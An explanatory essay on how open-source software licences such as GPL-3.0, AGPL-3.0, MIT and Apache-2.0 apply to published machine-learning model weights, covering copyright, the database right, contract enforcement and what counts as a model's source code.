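# Why open-source software licences fit poorly to published machine-learning models

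## How software licences work and what a published model is

An open-source software licence is a standard legal text through which the owner of a program gives everyone permission to run, copy, change and share it. The licences in common use are older than today's machine learning. The MIT licence dates from the 1980s and Apache-2.0 from 2004. The current GNU General Public License (GPL-3.0) dates from 2007, as does its variant for network software, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL-3.0). Developers of machine-learning models adopted these licences unchanged. For example, Google researchers released the language model BERT under Apache-2.0 in 2018.

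A model differs from an ordinary program because its most valuable part is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer worked out from data and no human wrote. People fine-tune, merge and compress these files and train other models on their outputs, but open-source software licences have no words for these practices. How much this matters depends on how a licence binds people.

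### Permission with conditions

Copyright law reserves certain acts to the author of a work, mainly copying it, adapting it and distributing it to the public. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission infringes the copyright. A licence gives that permission, usually on conditions, and a person who breaks the conditions is acting without permission.

A licence's conditions bind only people who need its permission. To restrict an act that copyright leaves free, an owner has to get the other party to agree to a contract, which is hard to arrange for a file that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It describes open-source licences as one-sided grants that take effect without any act of assent, citing *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 US appeals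 court decision. A separate acceptable-use policy binds a downloader only if they have agreed to it or the law treats them as having agreed.

Section 9 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), whose wording here matches that of GPL-3.0, sets out this mechanism explicitly. Anyone may receive and run a copy without accepting the licence. Only the licence grants permission to modify the work or pass on copies, so "these actions infringe copyright if you do not accept this License", and anyone who does them thereby accepts it. Under section 8, breaking the conditions ends the licence, but a first-time violator who corrects the violation within 30 days of a notice regains it permanently.

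Licences differ mainly in how much they require of users. A permissive licence allows almost any use and requires little more than keeping notices. Under the MIT licence, copies must carry the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache-2.0 also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to mark the changed files. It expressly grants a patent licence, which ends for a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. A company may build code under either licence into a closed product and sell it.

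The GPL is a response to the way permissive licences let a company turn a free program into a proprietary one. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a machine can run but a person can barely follow. Suppose a programmer publishes a text editor under a permissive licence, and a company improves it and sells the result only as object code, on terms that forbid copying. The company's customers cannot see how the editor works, repair it or lawfully pass it on, even though it is based on a free program.

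The stated purpose of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) is to keep every version of a program free for all its users. It relies mainly on two conditions. Anyone who distributes a modified version must license the whole of it under the GPL, and anyone who distributes object code must also supply the "Corresponding Source", the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify the work. Distributors may charge for copies but may not add restrictions. A licence that requires modified versions to carry the same licence and come with their source is called a copyleft licence.

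Both duties depend on the verb "convey", which in GPL-3.0 means letting other people make or receive copies. A firm that rewrites a GPL text editor and uses it only in its own offices conveys nothing and owes nobody its source code. The same is true of a firm that lets the public use the editor through a website, since nobody receives a copy. AGPL-3.0 extends the duty to share source code to some of these online uses. As Linux Pro Magazine's *Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License Version 3* reported at the time, it is GPL-3.0 with one added term, which requires an operator who modifies the program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. Lawyers call such a term a network clause.

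The wording of both GNU licences allows them to cover works other than code. The preamble of the *GNU General Public License* (GPL-3.0) describes it as a licence "for software and other kinds of works", and the licence defines "the Program" as any copyrightable work licensed under it. A research group can therefore apply the GPL to a model without contradicting the licence's wording, provided that copyright protects models.

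### The parts of a model release

A published model is usually a folder of files. The largest holds the weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output. Architecture code specifies how many layers the model has and what each layer computes from the previous layer's output. Inference code loads the weights and runs the model on an input, and small configuration files record settings such as the vocabulary. Most releases also have a model card, a page of documentation with a machine-readable header where the publisher can name a licence.

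Developers often release a model's weights for anyone to download without releasing the training data or training code. Chae and colleagues note that most open foundation models are therefore open-weight rather than open-source.

The parts of a release and the models and datasets it builds on can carry different licences. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MixLoRA. Its makers published it under Apache-2.0, but they had fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which has Meta's own licence, using a dataset whose Creative Commons licence bars commercial use.

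Training produces the weights. The developer starts from random numbers, runs the model on examples, measures the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights *w* by *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. Large models need an enormous number of these steps. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining takes about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or several months on thousands of processors. Reusing a finished model can take a single processor, which is why so many people build on models that others have trained.

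There are several ways to do it, and they treat the original file differently:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, typically far less of it. The result is a file of the same shape with different numbers.
- An adapter leaves the original numbers alone and stores a small correction in a separate file. In the common kind, LoRA, the correction to a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in the original, or 0.4%. The adapter is useless without the model it corrects.
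- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one file, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.
- Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes less storage. A model of 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and behaves much as before.
- Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer might collect a million translations from a large model and train a small one to reproduce them. No number from the large model's file enters the small one's.

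Duan and colleagues also mapped which models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from which. Fine-tuning accounted for 50% of the links, adapters for 33%, quantisation for 10% and merging for 4%. Distillation, which is not one of these four categories, is harder to trace because the new file need not resemble the old one.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. A company can let users do this on their own devices, but must then give them the weights. It can instead offer a hosted service, where the model stays on the company's machines and users send inputs and receive only outputs through a website or programming interface.

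### Which licences models carry

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models, and surveys of model licences mostly count the labels that publishers choose there. Duan and colleagues counted these labels on 14 October 2024 for *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*. Of 1,050,569 models, 152,317 carried Apache-2.0 and 61,974 carried MIT. Among the GNU licences, GPL-3.0 appeared on 1,968 models, AGPL-3.0 on 595, and GPL-2.0 or a GPL label without a version number on 429. Together, the GNU licences covered less than 0.3% of the models on the site, about one for every 70 under Apache-2.0 or MIT.

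The site has grown a great deal since then. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it passed 2 million public models in 2025, and RedMonk, a firm of software-industry analysts, scanned about 2.9 million in May 2026 for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026). The ranking of the most common licences has not changed. RedMonk found about two and a half times as many models under Apache-2.0 as under MIT, the same ratio as in October 2024. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the Open Source Definition.

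Responsible-AI licences such as OpenRAIL, which forbid certain uses of a model, are the next most common family after Apache-2.0 and MIT. They made up 24.0% of 174,163 licensed repositories in January 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), and 12.1% in 2025, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).

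A site-wide count gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a model with millions of users. Chae and colleagues instead examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Apache-2.0 covered 223 of them and MIT 63. They list no model under the GPL or AGPL, and few of the licensed models could be under either. Only 12 fall outside the permissive licences and the developers' own licences and terms with use policies attached, and some of those 12 have texts such as a modified MIT licence.

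Alibaba's choices weigh heavily in that sample because its Qwen models make up 19.2% of it and nearly all use Apache-2.0. But other developers are also moving toward Apache-2.0. Google's Gemma models were under Google's own terms in January 2026. By 19 November, the Gemma 4 model listed in *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) was under Apache-2.0, as were the Qwen3.5 models listed with it.

Copyleft licences are rare on models, and rarest on the most used ones, though some models for programming work use them. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), with figures updated to May 2026, found 2,998 Apache-2.0 models and 622 MIT models for writing software, and fewer under GPL-3.0 and AGPL-3.0.

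Most model repositories name no licence. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found none on 65% of them, and RedMonk's figure two years later was almost 70%. The figure was only 15% among the 500 most-downloaded models, so most of the models without a licence are less popular ones. A missing licence does not put a model in the public domain. If copyright protects the weights, a publisher who grants no licence has given no general permission to copy or change them, whatever the publisher intended by uploading the file.

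All these counts rely on licence labels, which are sometimes wrong. RedMonk points to models that carry an Apache licence although their makers trained them using Llama, which Meta's terms do not permit. A publisher cannot grant rights it does not have. Such errors inflate the permissive total somewhat, but they could hardly hide many GPL models.

### The claim, and five uses of one model

In their 2024 paper, Duan and colleagues make two complaints about using software licences for models. The first is that most of these licences have no clauses on machine-learning activities, so a reader must guess whether fine-tuning is "modification" or whether a distilled model is "based on" its teacher. The second is that most do not cover publishing a model as a service, although many companies deploy models this way. AGPL-3.0 is the obvious exception on services, at least in part, because it has a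 network clause.

The poor fit matters most for copyleft licences. A company that uses a model under MIT or Apache-2.0 must provide some notices at most, so an unclear clause rarely has serious consequences. Under a copyleft licence, whether the company must publish its own work can depend on how an unclear clause is read.

A single example makes this concrete. A university trains a model that translates between two languages. It publishes the weights, the configuration, the architecture code and a script for running the model, and keeps the training text and training code to itself. It wants improvements to flow back to the public, so it chooses GPL-3.0, or alternatively AGPL-3.0. Real releases of this sort exist: the Vietnamese language model PhoBERT is under AGPL-3.0, and the Chinese-language CKIP-Transformers are under GPL-3.0. A company then downloads the university's model and does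 one of five things:

- (a) It hosts the model unchanged as a paid translation service. Customers receive translations and no copy of the weights.
- (b) It fine-tunes the model on legal documents and hosts the improved version. Customers again receive only translations.
- (c) It fine-tunes the model and ships the new weights inside a phone app, so that every customer holds a copy.
- (d) It trains an adapter for legal language and ships only that. Customers fetch the university's weights for themselves and load the two files together.
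- (e) It has the model translate several million sentences, trains a smaller model on the results, and sells the smaller model as its own.

In each case the company profits from the university's work, and in all but (a) it has also made something the university would like published. The cases differ in whether the company changes the university's numbers, whether anyone outside the company receives a copy of them, and whether the product contains them at all.

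## Whether model weights are something a copyright licence can govern

The five uses of the university's model all raise the question of what its licence requires of the company. That assumes the licence can require anything. An open-source licence gets its force from copyright, and copyright may not cover a file of learned numbers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, make a detailed case that it does not. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Lemley a law professor at Stanford. They write mainly about the terms of use that AI companies attach to their models, but they apply the same reasoning to open-source licences. In outline:

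1. A licence's conditions bind only people who need the permission it gives.
2. People need permission to copy, change or share weights only if the publisher holds some right over them.
3. An automated process sets the weights, so they probably have no human author, and copyright requires one.
4. A company can therefore use the weights and ignore the conditions.

### Conditions and promises

The main US authority on how open-source conditions bind people is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 appeals court decision. Robert Jacobsen published software for controlling model trains under the Artistic License, which let people modify and distribute the code provided that they kept its notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into its own product without the notices. The trial court thought the company had at most broken a contractual promise. The appeals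 court disagreed and read "provided that" as making the permission conditional, so anyone who ignored the conditions was copying without permission and infringing copyright.

An owner who claims breach of contract must prove that the two sides made an agreement, which a copyright claim does not require, and must also persuade a court that misuse of something given away free caused a loss.

GPL-3.0 uses the same form of words as the Artistic License when it lets people convey modified versions "provided that you also meet all of these conditions". Apache-2.0 has a similar clause. However, Henderson and Lemley note that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is tied to an act that copyright reserves to the owner. The GPL's duty to supply source code easily meets this test because it applies when someone distributes copies.

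These conditions are therefore strong where copyright exists but have no effect where it does not. Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde write in *Open sourcing AI* that an open-source licence is not triggered if neither copyright nor a related right protects the thing it is applied to.

### Authorship in US law

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture that an AI system had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

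Thaler's case concerned a work with no human contribution. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes how it left open the amount of human contribution that copyright requires. Jason Allen's lawsuit raises that question directly. He made a prize-winning picture with extensive use of the image generator Midjourney, and is asking a federal court to overturn the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

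Neither case is about weights, so Henderson and Lemley argue by analogy. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist, where the client says what the picture should show and the artist decides how to draw it. A developer who trains a model is in much the same position. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets the model's billions of weights.

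Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. US copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Object code seems to be a counterexample, since it is also a string of numbers for a machine, and a US appeals court held in 1983 that copying it infringes copyright. They answer that object code derives from source code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. The difference is real, because a compiler preserves a programmer's choices in another form, whereas the same training code can produce a model that translates Welsh or one that writes Python, depending on the data.

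The choice of data might be creative. US law protects a collection if someone selected or arranged its contents with some originality, though the protection does not extend to the contents. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available on the web qualifies. The university could have a better claim if its linguists picked the training texts by hand. Even then, its copyright would be in the collection of texts, and the weights would count as an adaptation only if they were substantially similar to that collection. A table of numbers seldom resembles a set of sentences. The university could instead argue that the model has memorised texts it owns, but the same argument would help outsiders whose works were in the training data claim that the weights contain copies of them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) examines whether weights contain such copies.

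The best argument for treating a developer as the author of model weights comes from photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had produced the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. A developer similarly sets up the training and then lets a machine run it. In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, Sousa e Silva (2024) gives a version of this argument, that high-level control of the training might be enough for authorship. But Sousa e Silva also recognises that the argument is weakened because the result of training is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret. A photographer has a fair idea of what the picture will look like, whereas no developer could say in advance what any particular weight will be.

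Opinion in the United States leans against copyright in weights, but the courts have not settled the question. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, calls such copyright unlikely and says that no US decision had squarely established it by mid-2026. Chae and colleagues reach the same view. Meta came close to testing the question in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

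### Europe and the database right

EU copyright law protects a computer program that is its author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice has held that an element fails this test when its technical function dictates its form. Sousa e Silva considers this a harder obstacle to protecting model weights than authorship, because a weight can be expressed only as the number it is.

The EU also has a separate right for databases, which doesn't require creativity. For 15 years, whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. Sousa e Silva argues that if this right covers weights, it also covers fine-tuned versions that still contain a substantial part of the original, and that it "would give some teeth to open-source licensing conditions" even where nobody had agreed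 to a contract.

This is the most serious answer to Henderson and Lemley's conclusion, although Sousa e Silva published it earlier. It can concede that weights have no author and still give the publisher a right that binds strangers. It does have to pass two tests:

- A database is a collection of independent items that people can access individually. A single weight tells nobody anything, which counts against the claim. But the Court of Justice has read the definition broadly. It accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and it judges the value of an extracted item by what it is worth to anyone interested in it.
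- The investment must go into obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In 2004 the court held that money spent on creating them does not count. Training costs a great deal, but it looks like creation.

Sousa e Silva answers the investment objection by suggesting that the numbers already existed, in some sense, in the training data, and that training collects and organises them. This is hard to reconcile with the court's 2004 decision on football fixture lists. The team names and dates also existed before the league paired them, but the court still treated the pairing as creation. The database right is therefore a possible but weak basis for a licence on weights.

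The database right also protects only makers based in the EU. A licence can set conditions on this right only if it covers it. GPL-3.0 might, because its definition of copyright includes "copyright-like laws that apply to other kinds of works", but whether a database right is copyright-like is open to argument.

The United Kingdom has its own database right with the same rule about investment. It also has an unusual provision that could suit model publishers. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The university made the arrangements for training its model. But *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* sets out a reading in which the section only identifies the author, and the work must still be original to have copyright. The UK chapter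 of Chambers' guide calls the argument for weights conceivable but untested, and adds that the High Court did not decide whether copyright exists in weights in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a 2025 case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The provision also may not last long, because the government would prefer to repeal it, as RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* explains.

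### Patents, secrecy and the other files

A patent protects an invention, which a list of numbers is not, though a system or method that uses the numbers can be. The UK Supreme Court held in *Emotional Perception* (2026) that a neural network is a computer program, but that this did not rule out a patent on a system combining a neural network with a database, a communications network and a user's device. A patent would reach further than copyright in one respect, because patent law reserves the use of an invention to its owner and so could cover a company that only hosts the model. But a publisher has to apply for a patent and show that the invention is new, and most of what a translation model does is not new.

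Companies that keep their weights private rely on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the weights generally ends that protection, as Chambers' UK chapter notes. An open-weight publisher therefore lacks the most dependable legal protection available for closed weights.

Copyright covers the code and documentation much more clearly than the weights, because people write them. It protects the university's architecture code, its script for running the model and the text of its model card. If the company copies the script into its phone app, the GPL's conditions apply to the script. But the company can easily do without the script. Henderson and Lemley point out that many programs can load and run published weights, and that a developer may reverse-engineer the format to write another. Copyright in the code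 therefore gives the university little control over the weights, which are what the company wants.

### When a licence is also a contract

A publisher with no copyright in a model's weights can still try to hold users to an agreement. Most US courts will find an agreement if a website shows its terms conspicuously and the visitor goes on to use the site. Meta makes people click to accept its licence before they download Llama from the official page, but a model under the GPL often comes with only a licence file or a label.

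GPL-3.0 is also hard to enforce as a contract if no copyright covers the weights. Under section 9, people accept the licence only by doing something that would otherwise infringe copyright. Modifying and distributing such weights would infringe nothing, so a company that fine-tunes and sells the model would have given no sign of agreeing to the licence.

For ordinary software, the GPL has had some success as a contract. In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, sued the television maker Vizio in a California state court. It had bought Vizio televisions that ran programs under the GPL and a related licence, and it wanted the source code. The Conservancy sued as a buyer whom the licences were meant to benefit and did not rely on any copyright of its own. Vizio moved the case to a federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced the claim. The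 federal judge sent it back in May 2022, reasoning that a promise to supply source code goes beyond anything copyright law provides. In December 2023 the state court refused to rule for Vizio without a trial.

If the Conservancy's theory is right, customers who buy the phone app in example (c) could demand source code without waiting for the university to act. But the theory does not help with weights that copyright doesn't protect, because a company can distribute them without the licence, which Vizio could not do with the copyrighted programs in its televisions.

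Even if the university obtained a clear agreement, a US court might refuse to enforce it, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that this can apply even to material that copyright leaves unprotected, since otherwise a private contract could recreate a right that Congress withheld. Courts disagree about how far the rule goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a licence sold with a database because it considered a contract between two parties not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 another rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. A California judge went further in 2024, in a case about the collection of public posts from the social network X, and reasoned that terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users would amount to a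 private copyright system.

A term that only forbids copying is the most vulnerable to this objection. The GPL's duty to supply source code may be less vulnerable because, as the federal judge in the Vizio case reasoned, copyright law never requires anyone to publish source. A copyleft licence could therefore be easier to enforce as a contract than a ban on commercial use, if the publisher can show that there was a contract.

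Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose the university requires users to click to accept the licence before downloading the weights. A student does so, then uploads the weights to another site without the licence. The company gets its copy there, so it has not agreed to the contract. The university might sue the student, but that would not stop the company from selling its product. If copyright covered the weights, the university could enforce it against both of them. According to Henderson and Lemley, people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and an open licence makes this more likely because it invites everyone to share the file.

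### Weights as data

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for grading how open a model release is. They regard a model's weights as data rather than software. In their view, an open-source licence covers the code that defines the model's architecture but not the weights, which an open-data licence suits better.

This overstates the limits of software licences, at least for the GPL, whose wording is not confined to code. The classification is also less settled than White and colleagues suggest. The UK Supreme Court called a neural network a program because it is in substance a set of instructions to a computer. The decision was about patents, but it is in tension with the idea that the numbers inside the network are only data.

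Some data licences have the practical advantage of relying on more than copyright, because their drafters had long dealt with material that copyright might not protect. The Open Database License, for example, is written as a copyright licence, a database right licence and a contract. For a university in the EU, it covers the possible grounds of protection more clearly than GPL-3.0 does. But calling weights data does not create a right over them. In the United States, which has no database right, a data licence on weights that copyright does not protect has the same contract problems as the GPL.

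### What depends on the answer

If copyright protects the weights, the university's licence has full legal force. The company's obligations in each of the five examples then depend on how the licence's terms apply to models.

If nothing protects the weights, the GPL governs only the code and the documentation, and the publisher can do little more than ask users to follow its terms for the weights. A publisher who chose MIT or Apache-2.0 loses only the ability to require notices, but one who chose a copyleft licence loses the ability to make others share their improvements, which was the reason for choosing it. Users also become free to copy the many models on Hugging Face that have no licence, as far as the publisher's rights in the weights are concerned.

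The company would have no copyright in its own fine-tuned weights either. If it ships them inside a phone app, the university could extract and publish them, unless encryption or the app's terms of use prevent it. If the company hosts the model instead, the weights stay on its servers and trade-secret law protects them. Without copyright in weights, companies that host models would therefore have an advantage over those that distribute them.

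If the EU database right covers model weights, its protection would depend on where the licensor is based and where the app is sold. A university in Paris could use the right to enforce its licence against an app sold in Germany, but not against the same app sold in Texas. A university in Texas could not use the right in either place. A company that sells one app worldwide would probably follow the strictest country's rules, so the licence could affect its conduct even where it had no legal force.

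Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights has a similar effect. Open-source projects have traditionally relied on warning letters more than lawsuits, as Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde note, and a letter can work without a court deciding whether copyright exists. A cautious company that cannot rule out copyright will either comply with the GPL or choose another model, which is often easier because so many are available under Apache-2.0.

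## What counts as the source code of a model

Suppose copyright protects the university's weights and the company ships a fine-tuned version inside its phone app, as in example (c). Customers receive copies, so GPL-3.0 requires the company to give them the source code. The meaning of "source code" is clear for a text editor, but for a model it could mean anything from a weights file the company already has to training texts it has never seen.

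### The definitions in GPL-3.0

Section 1 of the Free Software Foundation's licence defines a work's source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as any other form. Neither definition mentions programming languages or compilers, so both can apply to a photograph, a font or a model as well as to a program.

The GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* allows the licence for any kind of work, provided it is clear what the work's source code is. Stutz is less cautious in *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information*, an essay on the GNU website, and argues that source code means different things for different works but that the GPL's definition holds for all of them. The definition works well for a poster, where the source is the layered image file rather than the flattened picture. It is harder to apply to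 a model because people can change one by training the existing weights further or by training again from the data, and the two methods need different materials.

Three other rules in GPL-3.0 determine what follows from each answer:

- If a work is already in source form, its Corresponding Source is the work itself. The distributor owes nothing more.
- If it is in object form, the distributor owes the full Corresponding Source, including scripts. General-purpose tools that the developer used unchanged, such as the PyTorch training library, are exempt.
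- Under section 12, someone who cannot meet the licence's conditions because of another obligation, such as a confidentiality agreement, may not convey the work at all.

### Three possible answers

The simplest answer is that the weights are the source code. Fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation and merging all start from existing weights, and they make up 97% of the links in Duan and colleagues' map of Hugging Face models. That figure overstates people's preference for weights, because outsiders cannot retrain a model without its data. But developers who have the data also start from existing weights when they want a modest change, because retraining from scratch costs far more.

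A contributor to *Training data access*, a thread on the OSI's forum, argues that a trained model is unlike object code because its mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. This argument is weak, since a compiled program's operations are exactly defined too.

If the weights are the source, the company must offer its customers the fine-tuned weights under GPL-3.0, in a form they can train further, but it can keep its legal documents private. If the app contains an encrypted file, or weights rounded to 4 bits, the company probably has to supply the ordinary 16-bit weights as well, because most people would rather modify those. The university can then get the improved model from any customer willing to share it. It does not learn how the company made the improvement, but it gets the same kind of material that it released.

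Another answer adds the training code. Fine-tuning a model requires a training program, settings such as the step size, and the code that cleaned and formatted the data. The company wrote its own fine-tuning scripts and can normally share them, so private data is still no obstacle. MG-BY-OS, a draft licence for models, took this approach. *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review* (Berkus, 2025) replies to a message in which the drafter said the licence required weights, code and scripts but no data.

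This compromise is hard to derive from the wording of GPL-3.0. If the weights are source code, the company must provide only the weights. If they are object code, it must provide whatever source is needed to generate them, and training requires data as well as code. To reach this compromise, a court would have to decide either that the weights and the training code together are the preferred form, or that data cannot be "source code" even in a licence that covers any kind of work. The university would also be asking for training code when it had not released its own.

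Under the strictest definition, a model's source code includes its training data. Training turns data and code into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into object code, and the GNU Project describes corresponding source as the source from which users can rebuild the same binary. Models rarely meet that description literally, because training involves random choices and parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, so two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. Someone with the data and the code could still build a similar model.

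On this view, the company must supply its legal documents and its fine-tuning code. It must also supply the university's original training text and code, which it has never had, because the duty covers the whole work and not only the company's changes. The GNU Project's answers on ordinary software don't relieve the company of this duty. The Project says that supplying only the differences from a standard version is not enough, and it makes no exception for a component whose source the distributor has no right to share. It explains that such an exception would let companies withhold the source of all sorts of modifications.

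The company's own data could be as much of a problem. The legal documents might be clients' confidential contracts, or texts that the company may lawfully train on but not republish. In either case, the company could use the fine-tuned model internally but could not lawfully distribute it.

### Asking for data that the publisher withheld

If training data is part of the source, nobody except the university can lawfully distribute the weights it released, even unchanged, because nobody else can supply the data. The university itself breaks no rule. The GNU Project explains that a developer is not bound by its own licence, although it will lose moral standing if it does what the licence forbids to others. In theory, the university could therefore keep its own training data secret while demanding that the company publish the company's data.

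A court would probably resist this reading, because it would mean that nobody could use a public licence meant for sharing the model. By publishing only the weights under the GPL, the university also suggested that it regarded them as the source. This is the best argument that the weights are enough when a model is released without its data.

The university could remove the doubt when it publishes the model. Section 7 of GPL-3.0 lets copyright holders add permissions, so the university could declare that anyone who supplies the weights in trainable form has supplied the source. If it had built its model on someone else's GPL model, it would also need that copyright holder's agreement. Requiring people to supply the training data is harder. If the licence does not already require the data, the added requirement is a further restriction, which section 7 is meant to let recipients remove.

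### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software also requires the preferred form for modification, so the organisation had to work out what that means for a model. Its answer, the 2024 Open Source AI Definition, sets a standard for what counts as "Open Source AI". It does not change anyone's duties under the GPL, but a court or company unsure what "preferred form for modification" means for a model might still consult it.

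The Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any data that is public or for sale.

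The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes of data. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find data that the public can only inspect, and where to obtain data that others provide, including for a fee. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as patient records. The answers are stricter than the definition about the first class, because the definition asks only for a list of public data and where to find it.

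The university's model fails this standard. It has an OSI-approved licence but comes without training code or a description of the data. The volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it. They found that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components, had unsuitable terms or both.

The OSI gives two main reasons for not requiring developers to release all the training data. First, the volunteers who helped draft the definition considered the code for training and data processing more important for changing a system than access to the data. Second, the law can prevent developers from sharing the data. A hospital may be allowed to train on its patients' records but not to publish them, though with a good description of the data, another hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.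 Similarly, a text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The OSI thinks that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

The legal reason is an argument about which systems ought to qualify, and it has little bearing on what the preferred form for modification is. Part of a program's source code is still source code even if the programmer cannot lawfully publish it.

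### The case for data as source

FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that the OSI's definition "makes no sense" because training data is how a neural network gets programmed. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, would apply it both to the system's software and to its training data, which he regards as the model's source code.

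Data largely determines what a model can do, as Schneier says, but the GPL and the Open Source Definition define source code as the preferred form for changing a work, however the work was made. A company can adapt the university's model to legal language without editing the original training text. It would need that text to see what the model learned from, or to train a replacement without documents that turn out to be unlawful. The preferred form therefore depends on the change, while the GPL's definition assumes that one form is best for every change.

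*GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the OSI's forum, presents a small model built to show the danger of ignoring data. The model has 5 million parameters and only reproduces the source code of the 1994 Linux kernel, which is under GPL-2.0. The weights were published under the MIT licence, and the post argues that the release complied with a draft of the OSI's definition. Anyone who wanted to modify this model's contents would ask for the kernel's code, so the training data is clearly the source here. The example is deliberately extreme, though, and applies to the passages that an ordinary model has memorised much more than to a general ability to translate.

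In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026), the Open Source Initiative (OSI) accepts that people can fine-tune open weights but says that weights alone limit both study and modification. It still asks for the training data or a detailed account of it. In the OSI's own example, researchers used the full training dataset of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. They inserted new information into the data and watched the model memorise and forget it. A description of the data would have been a poor substitute, so the example favours releasing the data itself.

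### The Free Software Foundation's position

The Free Software Foundation asks for more than the OSI but does not call training data source code. Its executive director, Kooyman, and its licensing manager, Siewicz, say in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, slides for a February 2025 talk, that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. They also say that the parts of a machine-learning system that are not software have "no equivalent of 'source code'".

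That remark is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's condition for using the GPL on works other than software, which is that it must be clear what the source code is. If weights and data have no equivalent of source code, they do not meet this condition, and the Foundation's own guidance is a reason not to publish weights under the GPL. Kooyman and Siewicz do not draw this conclusion, and they describe their criteria as work in progress.

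In the talk *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), the speakers said that fine-tuning is not enough because, as far as they knew, further training cannot remove a bias that a model has already learned. That claim is probably too strong, since fine-tuning can make biased outputs much rarer, but it is hard to show that the bias is gone.

In its 2024 statement, quoted by FOSS Force, the Foundation says that an application trained on medical records that nobody may publish is nonfree, but that using it could be "ethically excusable" if it helps to diagnose disease. A participant in another OSI forum thread, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, took this as a sign that the two organisations agree that data is not source code in the usual sense. Even if they do agree on that, the medical application could qualify as Open Source AI under the OSI's definition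 if its data were fully described, while the Foundation would still call it nonfree.

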